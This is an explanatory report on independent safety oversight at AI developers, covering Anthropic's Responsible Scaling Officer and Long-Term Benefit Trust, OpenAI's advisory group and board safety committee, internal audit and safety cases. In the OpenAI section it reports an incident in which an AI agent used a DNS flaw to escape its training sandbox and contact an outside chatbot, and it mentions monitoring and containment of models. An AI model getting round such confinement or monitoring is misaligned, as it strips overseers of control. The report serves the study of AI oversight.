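# Independent safety oversight roles inside AI developers: structure, conflicts of interest and accountability

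## What an independent safety role is and why companies create one

Companies that build advanced AI models mostly decide for themselves whether a new model is safe enough to train further, to hand to their own staff, or to release. An independent safety role, or oversight role, is held by a person or body whose job is to check those decisions and who is not responsible for building or selling the model. Some overseers are company officers. Others sit on the board, belong to a trust outside the company, or are sent in by an outside organisation.

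Suppose a developer has finished training a model and must decide whether to release it outside the company. Its testers have found that the model gives a biology undergraduate more help with a dangerous pathogen than anyone expected. Engineers have built filters that block most such requests, but nobody knows how long they will hold against people who work hard to get around them. A competitor plans to launch a similar model within the month.

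Before a model launch, product staff may have promised customers a release date while safety staff want more weeks of testing. The safety staff also have to work with the product team on the next model and don't want to antagonize them. Executives are responsible for both revenue and accidents. Investors gain from a launch and lose from a disaster, but they can lose no more than they paid for their shares. The public bears the rest of the risk and has no part in the decision. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors who read that warning can decline to buy shares, but the rest of the public has no similar way to avoid the risk.

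Release is the most visible of these decisions, but a check that begins at release would miss risks from models already in use inside the company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) places the near-term danger of sabotage by a misaligned model mainly inside AI companies, where a model that staff use heavily could influence how its successors are trained and distort the evidence about their safety.

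### Safety frameworks and risk reports

A company usually consults two kinds of document when it makes such a decision. One is a safety framework, a developer's published rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic published the first such framework, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have also drawn on these frameworks.

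Anthropic's framework, for example, sets a threshold at models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For models past that threshold, the company plans to keep filters in place, control who gets exemptions from them, protect the models against theft, and pay outsiders to look for weaknesses. It also recommends that any developer with such a model make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ a lot from another's. That is a fairly good reason to have the argument reviewed by someone who did not write it.

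A risk report is a developer's written argument about how dangerous its models are, often with a redacted public version. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. The company sets out which threats it considered, what its tests found, what safeguards it has, how much risk remains, and why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. Not every release comes with a report, but Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

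Anthropic's own experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the executive responsible for carrying out the framework, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the model. Ordinarily, people outside management learn of the decision only after it is made, when the two executives share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects some of Anthropic's directors and by design has no financial stake in the company.

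### Why a company might want a check, and why it might not

Schuett argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that a pause would be so expensive that the people involved have strong incentives to conclude that their safeguards are good enough, and may end up treating safety checks as a formality. Anthropic admits that safety work can conflict with its immediate commercial priorities. A company that recognizes this conflict has a reason to give part of the judgement to someone independent.

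This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. The people who build a model often also test it during training, and Schuett expects some of them to play down worrying results without noticing. The same problem affects the board, which is legally responsible for overseeing risk. Its non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and executives may tell the board what they think it wants to hear.

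Companies also create these roles to earn outside trust. Anthropic hopes that its external reviewers' judgements will carry weight with the public and with its own employees. Governments have begun to expect something similar. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The deadline follows from the Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in September. This motive deserves the most suspicion, because a company that only wants to appear overseen can do so with much less than real oversight requires. Schuett raises the same worry about audits in general.

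Companies also have understandable reasons to resist creating such a role, the most obvious being delay. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks internal auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of the methods, which could have added weeks or months. Schuett replies that delay can also benefit the company, since Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. That comparison seems weak, because someone checking for catastrophic risk would not have been looking for the kind of embarrassing mistakes Bard made.

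Leaks are a more serious worry. Each additional person who reads about training methods increases the chance that they reach a competitor, and a detailed account of what a model knows about pathogens can be dangerous in itself. Because companies can have legitimate reasons for secrecy, it is hard for outsiders to tell when a company is using it to avoid scrutiny.

Divided authority can also weaken oversight. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, repeats an old complaint about layered oversight: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". The safety team can become less careful because an auditor will check its work, while the auditor assumes the safety team has done the hard part.

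Companies also object that an overseer can stop only one company. Anthropic argues that if a single developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This may well be right in some cases, but any company that simply preferred not to stop could make the same argument. Anthropic appears to recognise this, since it requires both the board and the LTBT to approve the risk report when a comparison with the risks from other developers plays a major role in the case for going ahead.

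### The three lines model

Banks and other large companies have divided up risk management work for decades. They usually use the three lines model, which is maintained by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional association. The model's origins are unclear, but it became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors that Schuett cites, 75% said their organisation followed it.

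The first line is the people whose work creates the risk. At an AI company these are the research leads and product managers, and above them executives such as the chief technology officer. They build and sell the model and are also responsible for keeping it safe. The second line is made up of specialists in risk, law and compliance, who help set the rules, monitor whether people follow them, and challenge the people building the model. The third line is internal audit, which tests whether the controls work and reports to the board instead of to management. The board oversees all three lines, and outside auditors can add another opinion.

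In the biology case, the product team runs the filters and reports that they work. The risk staff set the standard the filters must meet and review the test results. Internal audit checks whether the test could have caught a bad filter and whether anyone left out unfavorable results. It then tells the board how far to trust what it has been told.

Risk staff and internal auditors can look alike from outside because both criticise the builders, but only risk staff contribute to management decisions. The IIA held, in the position paper it used until July 2026, that second-line roles such as risk staff are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines, because their advice and challenge are part of how management decides. Internal auditors protect their independence by refusing to make management decisions or to vouch for anything they recently ran themselves.

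A safety officer at an AI company who signs off on a release has taken part in the decision, so they cannot give the board an independent opinion of it. An auditor can give that opinion but cannot veto the release. A company that wants both an independent opinion and a veto needs two different people, or a body above management that can block releases.

The boundaries have become less clear recently. The IIA's *Statements of Position* page announces a revised model, dated 8 July 2026, which still treats internal audit as the independent third line. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, Marks complains that the model's new description of the second line, as people who provide "expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge", is so broad that it includes the finance department. AI developers have a similar problem, because the same safety researchers may build the filters and judge them.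 Schuett advised against giving second-line duties to technical safety, ethics and policy teams, who rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management.

When Schuett reviewed the evidence in 2022, there seemed to be no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. There was some research on internal audit alone, including a survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany, in which managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. However, the survey was small and measured perceived rather than actual risk. The model is useful for deciding who does which job, but its presence on an organisation chart is not evidence that a company is safe.

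### Five parts of independence

"Independent" can mean several things, and companies naturally prefer the meaning they already satisfy. It helps to test five parts separately.

The reporting line is the first thing to examine in an independent safety role, because it determines who receives the overseer's findings and whether anyone can soften them on the way. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) wants the head of internal audit to report primarily to the board and to meet with it without managers present.

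An overseer can have a financial conflict of interest through what it owns or what it earns. Anthropic bars an outside reviewing organisation, the individuals doing the review and everyone above them in that organisation from having a financial interest in Anthropic. It also says its reviewers should not be teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies. That wording still allows a reviewer that gets half its income this way, which would also hesitate to upset a client.

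Appointment and removal matter for much the same reason. Removal probably matters more, because the threat of it can affect every judgement a person makes after being appointed. The IIA makes the board responsible for hiring and firing the head of internal audit. Anthropic chooses its external reviewers in consultation with its board, and since version 3.2 of its policy took effect in April 2026, the LTBT has had to approve the choice.

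The IIA's standard is that internal auditors have "unfettered access to people, resources, and data". Few outsiders get anything close to that. Anthropic promises that its external reviewers will together see the whole risk report, with only the redactions that the law or its legal rights require, and it expects to spend some time on their questions. This gives reviewers generous access to the company's argument but much weaker access to the evidence behind it. Someone who reads only the report is unlikely to notice a test that the company never mentioned.

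The last part of independence is freedom to speak. Anthropic's external reviewers must protect confidential details such as a model's architecture or cost, but they may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Internal auditors normally report to the board and management, not to the public.

A role can do well on some of these and badly on others. The RSO works for Anthropic and helps make the decisions, so is close to the information but not at all detached from the company. OpenAI's outside evaluators have roughly the opposite problem, because being outsiders doesn't help them much with documents the company won't show them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said they would get "employee level" access, but according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot programme appears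 much more restrictive.

Even full marks on all five would not give an overseer the power to stop anything. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, interviewed in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), said that outside testers alone cannot change companies' behaviour. Among other things, she wanted companies to be required to fix the faults that testers find.

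### Four kinds of role

Most oversight roles at AI developers fall into four categories. The table shows the usual pattern, though individual companies depart from it. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in the second row is the OpenAI Foundation board committee that oversees safety and can delay releases.

| Kind of role | Example | Who appoints it | To whom it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company officer or review group | Anthropic's RSO | Management, sometimes with the board | The chief executive, sometimes also the board |
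| Board committee | OpenAI's SSC | The board, from its own members | The full board |
| Outside trust | Anthropic's LTBT | The company at first, later the trustees themselves | The purpose in its founding documents |
| Embedded assessor (an outside evaluator working on a developer's premises or systems) | The evaluators in OpenAI's pilot | An outside organisation, with the developer's agreement | That organisation, within the terms agreed with the developer |

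Distance from management increases roughly from the top of the table to the trust, but a more distant body does not necessarily have final authority. After reading the document Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the LTBT.

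## Setting up safety officers, review groups and internal audit

A company can create a safety role inside management without changing its charter or bringing in outsiders, but management can usually overrule whoever holds it just as easily. Anthropic requires one officer's approval alongside the chief executive's, while OpenAI has a group of senior staff who give advice.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

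Anthropic promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and has kept the post through every rewrite. The RSO is currently responsible for approving risk reports jointly with the chief executive, proposing changes to the policy, and checking major contracts against it. The RSO must also make sure the safety work has enough resources, handle reports of breaches, and decide what the policy means when the wording is unclear.

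The job now involves more interpretation. The early versions, as GovAI describes them, set out required safeguards for each level of capability and committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has asked for a strong argument that the risk is acceptable instead of fixing a list of safeguards for future models. The officer therefore has to decide whether an argument is convincing rather than check whether a listed safeguard is missing, and that decision is much harder for anyone else to check afterwards. The thresholds also take judgement. Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated AI research twice since February and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

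Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) appears able to block a release, because the chief executive and the RSO must both approve it. But Anthropic's policy contains no rule for resolving disagreements between them, specifies no reporting line for the RSO, and doesn't require the board's agreement before the chief executive replaces the RSO. If the chief executive can replace the RSO at will, the RSO can block a release only as long as the chief executive tolerates it. The two executives have less freedom to change the policy itself, because the board must approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

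In October 2024 the RSO post passed from one Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, to another, Jared Kaplan, who was also chief science officer. The current policy describes the RSO only as "a designated member of staff". A chief science officer understands how the models work, and researchers would struggle to mislead one. However, the same person also helps lead the research that the RSO is supposed to check, and so fills both the first and second lines of the three lines model.

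*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay on 30 November 2026. The company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause shows that Anthropic's management is willing to stop a release. It is weak evidence about the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who may have pushed for the pause or only accepted it.

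### OpenAI's advisory group and its equivalents elsewhere

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is made up of company leaders from different departments. Before a release, they read one report on whether the model has crossed a danger threshold and another on how well its safeguards work. They then judge the remaining risk and recommend whether to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The SAG cannot block a release by itself. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees the decision.

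These rules date from April 2025 and may not last. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, after a model called Astra came close to the critical threshold for cyberattacks. The process OpenAI described in November still included the SAG.

Other developers publish less about their internal roles, and these descriptions come from frameworks they issued in 2025. Google DeepMind has an AGI Safety Council, led by company co-founder Shane Legg, and a Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by the company's chief operating officer. Once a model reaches one of the company's danger thresholds, a governance body such as these councils must accept the safety argument before general release. At Microsoft, the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the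 final decision on release. At Meta, a leadership team decides, and it can approve a model, ask for more testing or require better safeguards. xAI planned to assign a "risk owner" to each major danger but did not say these owners could veto a release.

| Company | Role | Power on paper | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | RSO | Approves jointly with the chief executive | Not stated |
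| OpenAI | SAG | Advises | The company's leadership |
| Google DeepMind | Safety councils | Approve | Not stated |
| Microsoft | Executives for AI governance | Approve | Presumably the chief executive or board |
| Meta | Leadership team | Approves or sends back | Presumably the chief executive |
| xAI | Risk owners | Manage a risk | Management |

Most people in this table who have real authority also help run the business, which gives them both the standing to stop a launch and an incentive to let it go ahead.

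### From research to release at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and release. To move to the next stage, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) gives a detailed account in Japanese.

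During research, OpenAI relies on confinement and monitoring to prevent harm, rather than on a model's alignment (its tendency to behave as its developers intend), which it does not yet trust. Frontier models train without internet access, monitoring covers everything they generate, and a central system called Control Room can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

The review before staff start using a model deserves at least as much attention as the one before release. Once OpenAI's staff use a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. Before then, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easy it is to monitor, partly by replaying records of earlier coding work. It also installs the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that the public version will have.

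Before release, the company runs more evaluations, attacks its own safeguards with automated tools and publishes the results. For its most capable models, it also brings in outside testers. Reviewers go back over the alerts that monitoring raised during staff use. This seems especially valuable because the alerts come from real work, which gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested.

OpenAI says the SAG may check the decisions at each stage, but does not say it must. Any employee can propose that the company disclose a safety incident, and the SAG has the final say if staff disagree about publishing it.

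An incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026 shows why it matters who can give the order to stop. During a training task, an AI agent used a flaw in the system that matches internet names to addresses (DNS) to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The 35-second limit would not have helped much, because it applies only once someone gives the order. OpenAI now stops a job automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. For other kinds of failure, a company still needs to decide in advance who can stop a run at any hour without asking permission.

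### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It would like those documents to become full safety cases, but calls this goal an "aspirational north star".

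*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes three arguments that AI safety cases typically use. A developer can argue that the model cannot cause the harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it is unlikely to try. Each argument needs different evidence. For example, a test showing that a model cannot design a pathogen does not establish whether it would leak company secrets.

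A safety case for the training run in the September incident might have claimed that no model in the run could reach the internet. Supporting this would have required a further claim, that the network blocked every route out, and evidence for it. A reviewer could have asked for the list of routes and noticed that DNS was missing. The reviewer might have missed it too, but a reviewer who sees only that the company's test attacks failed has much less to question.

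A safety case also puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead. If they can't support a step in the argument, the reviewer can refuse approval without proving that the model is dangerous. The main weakness is that those same people usually write the case, and a long, well-organised document can make a poor argument look thorough. OpenAI accepts that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is difficult to predict.

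### NASA's separately funded authority

NASA has tried a stronger version of the internal reviewer. In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing all seven astronauts. Foam insulation had struck a wing during launch. Foam had come off on earlier flights without disaster, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. They did not pursue engineers' requests for images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit.

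The board that investigated the Columbia accident found that the shuttle programme funded the NASA safety staff who were supposed to check it. The board recommended an independent technical authority that would own the technical standards, have sole power to grant exceptions to them, and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. The authority would get its funding directly from NASA headquarters and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA later set up technical authorities that are funded separately from the programmes they oversee, and engineers who disagree with a programme manager can take the dispute up a separate reporting chain.

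The RSO has some of the same powers, since the officer interprets the standards and approves decisions. At least on paper, though, the RSO has no protected budget and is not barred from also holding a research job. The budget matters a lot because safety measures can use expensive computing power. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. A safety officer who has to ask the head of research for that capacity is in a weak position when the two disagree.

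An AI developer could copy NASA by having its board set the safety officer's budget and by choosing an officer with no role in research or sales. Board control of the budget would protect the officer from the research chief, but not from commercial pressure on the whole company, because the board also cares about revenue. NASA had a similar problem before the Columbia accident, when headquarters itself was pushing the shuttle programme to meet a deadline for the International Space Station.

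### What internal audit would do

Even a safety officer with a protected budget takes part in management's decisions. Schuett wants AI developers to set up internal audit, the third line, which takes no part in them. He uses the term for a permanent unit that usually reports through the board's audit committee, not for every test a company runs on itself.

Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to stronger controls, better fraud prevention and higher financial performance. It isn't clear how far these findings apply to catastrophic AI risk. Well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors, which could explain the link. Auditors can also find fraud from traces in the accounts, but a badly designed biology test leaves no such traces.

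*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes three things auditors could examine. The first is the models themselves, for example by checking whether a dangerous-capability test measures what it should. This gives the most direct evidence, but it needs scarce specialists and goes out of date quickly as people find new ways around safeguards. The second is the systems around the model, such as access controls and incident response, where ordinary IT audit skills are useful. The third is governance, including whether the rules for approving a release work and whether bad news reaches the board. Governance audits are the cheapest and stay valid the longest.

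A new audit unit should probably start with governance and the systems around the models. Outside evaluators already test the models themselves, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking whether companies followed their own safety frameworks.

Auditors begin the audit cycle by learning how the company works and where its largest risks are. They list everything they could examine, and the chief audit executive, who leads the unit, turns the list into a plan for the board to approve. Board approval makes it harder for management to steer auditors away from awkward subjects. The team then carries out the audits and reports what it finds.

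Annual audits may be too infrequent. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, which would mean about three releases between audits. They recommend auditing different subjects at different frequencies, with quick reviews or continuous checks for those that change fast.

Deciding how much access to give auditors is harder, because they may need anything from organisation charts to staff interviews, system logs and source code, and this access adds to the risk of leaks. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed team, in which an internal chief audit executive brings in outside specialists and gives them only the access they need. The specialists might work in a locked-down environment or have access for a limited time.

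### Auditing a required test

Suppose a company's framework requires a biological-misuse test on every version of a model before release. The board asks internal audit whether this happens.

The auditor starts with a list of the versions released in the past year. She takes it from the servers that deliver models to customers, because a version that skipped the safety process might not appear in the safety team's records. Of the 40 versions, 4 were major releases and 36 were minor updates. She decides to examine all the major releases and 12 randomly chosen updates.

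For each update, she collects the test log, the release time, the reviewer's name, and digital fingerprints of the tested and released models. All 16 have a passing test result dated before release. But for two, the fingerprints don't match, which means the company tested one version and released another. Engineers tell her that they made small fixes after the test and didn't think they needed to run it again. Nobody had written down how large a change had to be before it required a new test.

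She then compares the fingerprints of all 40 versions and finds two more mismatches among the updates. Her sample could easily have missed the problem. If 4 of the 36 updates are faulty, a random sample of 12 misses all of them about 18% of the time, and if only one is faulty, the sample misses it two times in three. Sampling finds common failures more reliably than rare ones, so when a single failure could be catastrophic and a computer can do the comparison, the auditor should check everything.

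The auditor reports to the board that 4 of the 40 released versions differed from the versions the company tested, so the company cannot show that those four passed. She explains the cause and recommends that the release system reject any model without a matching test. Managers can correct factual errors and add a response, but they can't rewrite the finding. The managers agree to make the change within a month and name the person responsible for it. Three months later, the auditor tries to release an untested version to check the fix.

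This audit would not show whether the biology test was any good. If the test is too easy, all 40 versions could pass this audit and still be dangerous. To find that out, someone who understands both biology and AI evaluation would have to audit the test itself. Such people are rare, and a developer can often offer them more interesting work building or testing models.

Schuett also warns that senior management can capture an audit unit. Reporting to the board helps, but auditors still depend on managers for information and may hope for another job in the company. An outside provider depends on the company in a different way, because it wants its contract renewed. Audits also create friction, mostly when they examine the models themselves, since these audits can directly delay a release.

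### How many companies have promised any of this

At the end of 2025, few developers had publicly committed to either a risk executive or internal audit. Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave quotations and reasons for each score.

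The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% because of its Responsible Scaling Officer, while Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. Anthropic also had the highest overall score, at only 34%, against a median of 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54% overall and 75% on governance. The low governance scores are therefore hard to attribute to immature science, since other developers had already made stronger commitments.

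These scores measure what companies put in their published frameworks, not what they do. A company that has an excellent audit team but never mentions it would score 0%, while one that ignores its own risk officer could still score well. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limit and that the scoring involves subjective judgement.

Several of the frameworks have changed since then. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, commits the company to estimating the probability and severity of harm from several kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and loss of control. Another weakness in the 2025 results was that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Estimating risk only partly addresses this, because it does not set a limit.

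Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026 and kept the RSO. According to Anthropic, the July version was still in force on 2 December. In that version, Anthropic promises a regular internal review of how it carries out the policy and a roughly annual third-party review of whether it followed its main procedures. The third-party review would probably catch the mismatched versions in the example if testing the released version were one of those procedures, but it does not assess whether the safety decisions were good. Anthropic does not say who conducts the internal review or whether the board receives the results, so that review falls short of what Schuett means by internal audit.

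## Giving a board committee or trust the power to stop a release

An overseer can stop a release that the chief executive wants only if it has authority that the chief executive can't take away. That authority usually has to come from the board or from whoever elects the board. OpenAI has given this authority to a committee of directors. Anthropic has a trust that chooses most of the directors.

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than to safety concerns (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The episode still shows the danger of relying on dismissal as a safety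 tool, because a board that can only fire the chief executive has to risk the whole company over a disagreement about one model. A power to block that model's release should be much easier to use.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024, shortly after the company began training a new frontier model. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Its nine members were four directors and five senior employees, including the chief scientist and the head of security. Because Altman was one of the directors, six of the nine worked for the company.

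The committee's 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes led to the creation of an independent board committee, which OpenAI announced that September in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, led the new committee. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. Altman gave up his committee seat. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases, and the committee could delay a release until they had dealt with its concerns. But OpenAI wrote that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", which left it unclear whether the committee could delay a release if the rest of the board disagreed.

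A year later OpenAI restructured. A nonprofit had controlled the business since the company's early days, and OpenAI's first plan would have ended that oversight, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, reviewed the plan and in October 2025 agreed not to object to a revised version. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds about 26% of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. Both states wrote the SSC's powers into their conditions for not objecting.

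In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the restructuring, called the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the original proposal. The committee itself may have gained less. In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed authority the committee already had.

On 9 September 2026, Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 4% risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within a year, and a 15% risk within three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make that risk acceptable, and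 that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices in particular.

### What the committee can order

The most precise public account of the committee's powers is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI. Under the agreement, the committee can "require mitigation measures", including halting a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. OpenAI also agreed to a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

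Kolter has described the power more modestly. He told O'Brien that the committee could "request delays". In May 2026 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes this testimony and adds that, according to Kolter, nobody had pushed back. "Request" may just be a polite word, used when both sides know the committee could insist. But if the company has agreed every time, it is still unknown what would happen if it refused.

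The scope of the power is also uncertain. The approval right covers "safety and security", but OpenAI has published neither the contract nor its interpretation of those words. The memorandum lets the committee oversee both "model development and deployment", but the only drastic measure it mentions is halting a release. The committee could reasonably argue that stopping a training run, or cutting off staff access to a model, is also a mitigation measure. It would be better to settle this question before an emergency.

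As chair, Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives whatever the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety and security. These rights don't entitle him to an alarming test result that management hasn't yet shared with the directors, and the memorandum sets no deadline for telling either them or him.

The company must also give the Foundation reasonable access to research, models and employees, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. This right is strong, but using it takes time and people, and the committee's members are part-time directors. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

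The memorandum contains no rule on whether the Foundation's full board can reverse a halt. The committee gets its authority from a written consent that the board adopted on 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has not published. A board can ordinarily take back powers it has delegated, and the memorandum seems to allow for this, because it requires the Foundation to give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. The attorney general does not have to approve the change, and the notice could be very short, since the memorandum sets no minimum. The attorney general must get at least 21 days' notice, however, before the Foundation consents to a change of control of the company. OpenAI only has to send the attorney general material amendments to the contract behind the approval right "promptly".

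### Two boards with mostly the same members

According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreement, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the company it oversees. The exceptions are Kolter and Christiano. Most of the directors are therefore overseeing their own work, whatever their outside ties. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals, but she said of directors who serve on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

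Both states required OpenAI to add, within a year, a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. Christiano was appointed about six weeks before the deadline. Even the *OpenAI Report Card*, which complains that OpenAI did the bare minimum, accepts that the appointment met the requirement. California's wording called for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter. It seems strained to read "current" as meaning already on the board in October 2025, which would rule out Christiano. Two other directors who joined in July 2026 sit on both boards.

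If the committee still has the four members it had in 2025, plus Christiano, three of its five members sit on the company's board. Those three could outvote Kolter and Christiano and let a release go ahead. But if all five agreed to halt a release, the committee would be in a stronger position than the gaps in the memorandum suggest. With everyone present and a simple majority deciding, all six of the Foundation's other directors, including Altman, would have to vote together to overturn the decision.

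OpenAI's case for the arrangement depends mainly on the directors' legal duties. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. A person who sits on both boards should therefore have the same aim in both roles, at least on this subject. Directors who already follow the business can probably also judge a launch faster than outsiders, which is a practical argument for some overlap.

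OpenAI also agreed that most of the company's directors must be independent, although the company's board decides who counts as independent. Directors on both boards must take annual training in their duties. The company's chief compliance officer gives this training with outside lawyers, which is questionable because the training concerns loyalty to the nonprofit. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, before the final terms, OpenAI (2025) said that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations". It did not answer a news organisation's questions about safeguards for the Foundation's independence, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

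The mission-only duty improves on ordinary company law, but a breach would be hard to prove. A director could sincerely believe that humanity benefits if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful competitors, and that staying ahead requires the revenue from this launch. That director would be considering only the mission and would still vote the way an investor would. Directors without a seat on the company's board might reach the same conclusion, but they would have less incentive to do so.

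### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The LTBT has no general power over releases, but it elects and removes directors, who oversee the chief executive. Anthropic explained in 2023 that a public benefit corporation lets its directors weigh the public interest against profit, but only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. Directors who want to keep their seats therefore have a reason to put stockholders first. To counter this, Anthropic made the trust a stockholder with no financial interest in the company.

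The Trust is a "purpose trust", which serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries, and its purpose is the same as Anthropic's. It holds a special class of stock, Class T. This stock at first let the Trust elect one of five directors, and the number was to rise to three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic wanted a gradual start so that it could correct mistakes in an untested design.

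Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and the Trust now elects four of seven directors. The *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed for the sale describes five classes of stock. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) explains how the classes relate to one another.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power | Financial stake |
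|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
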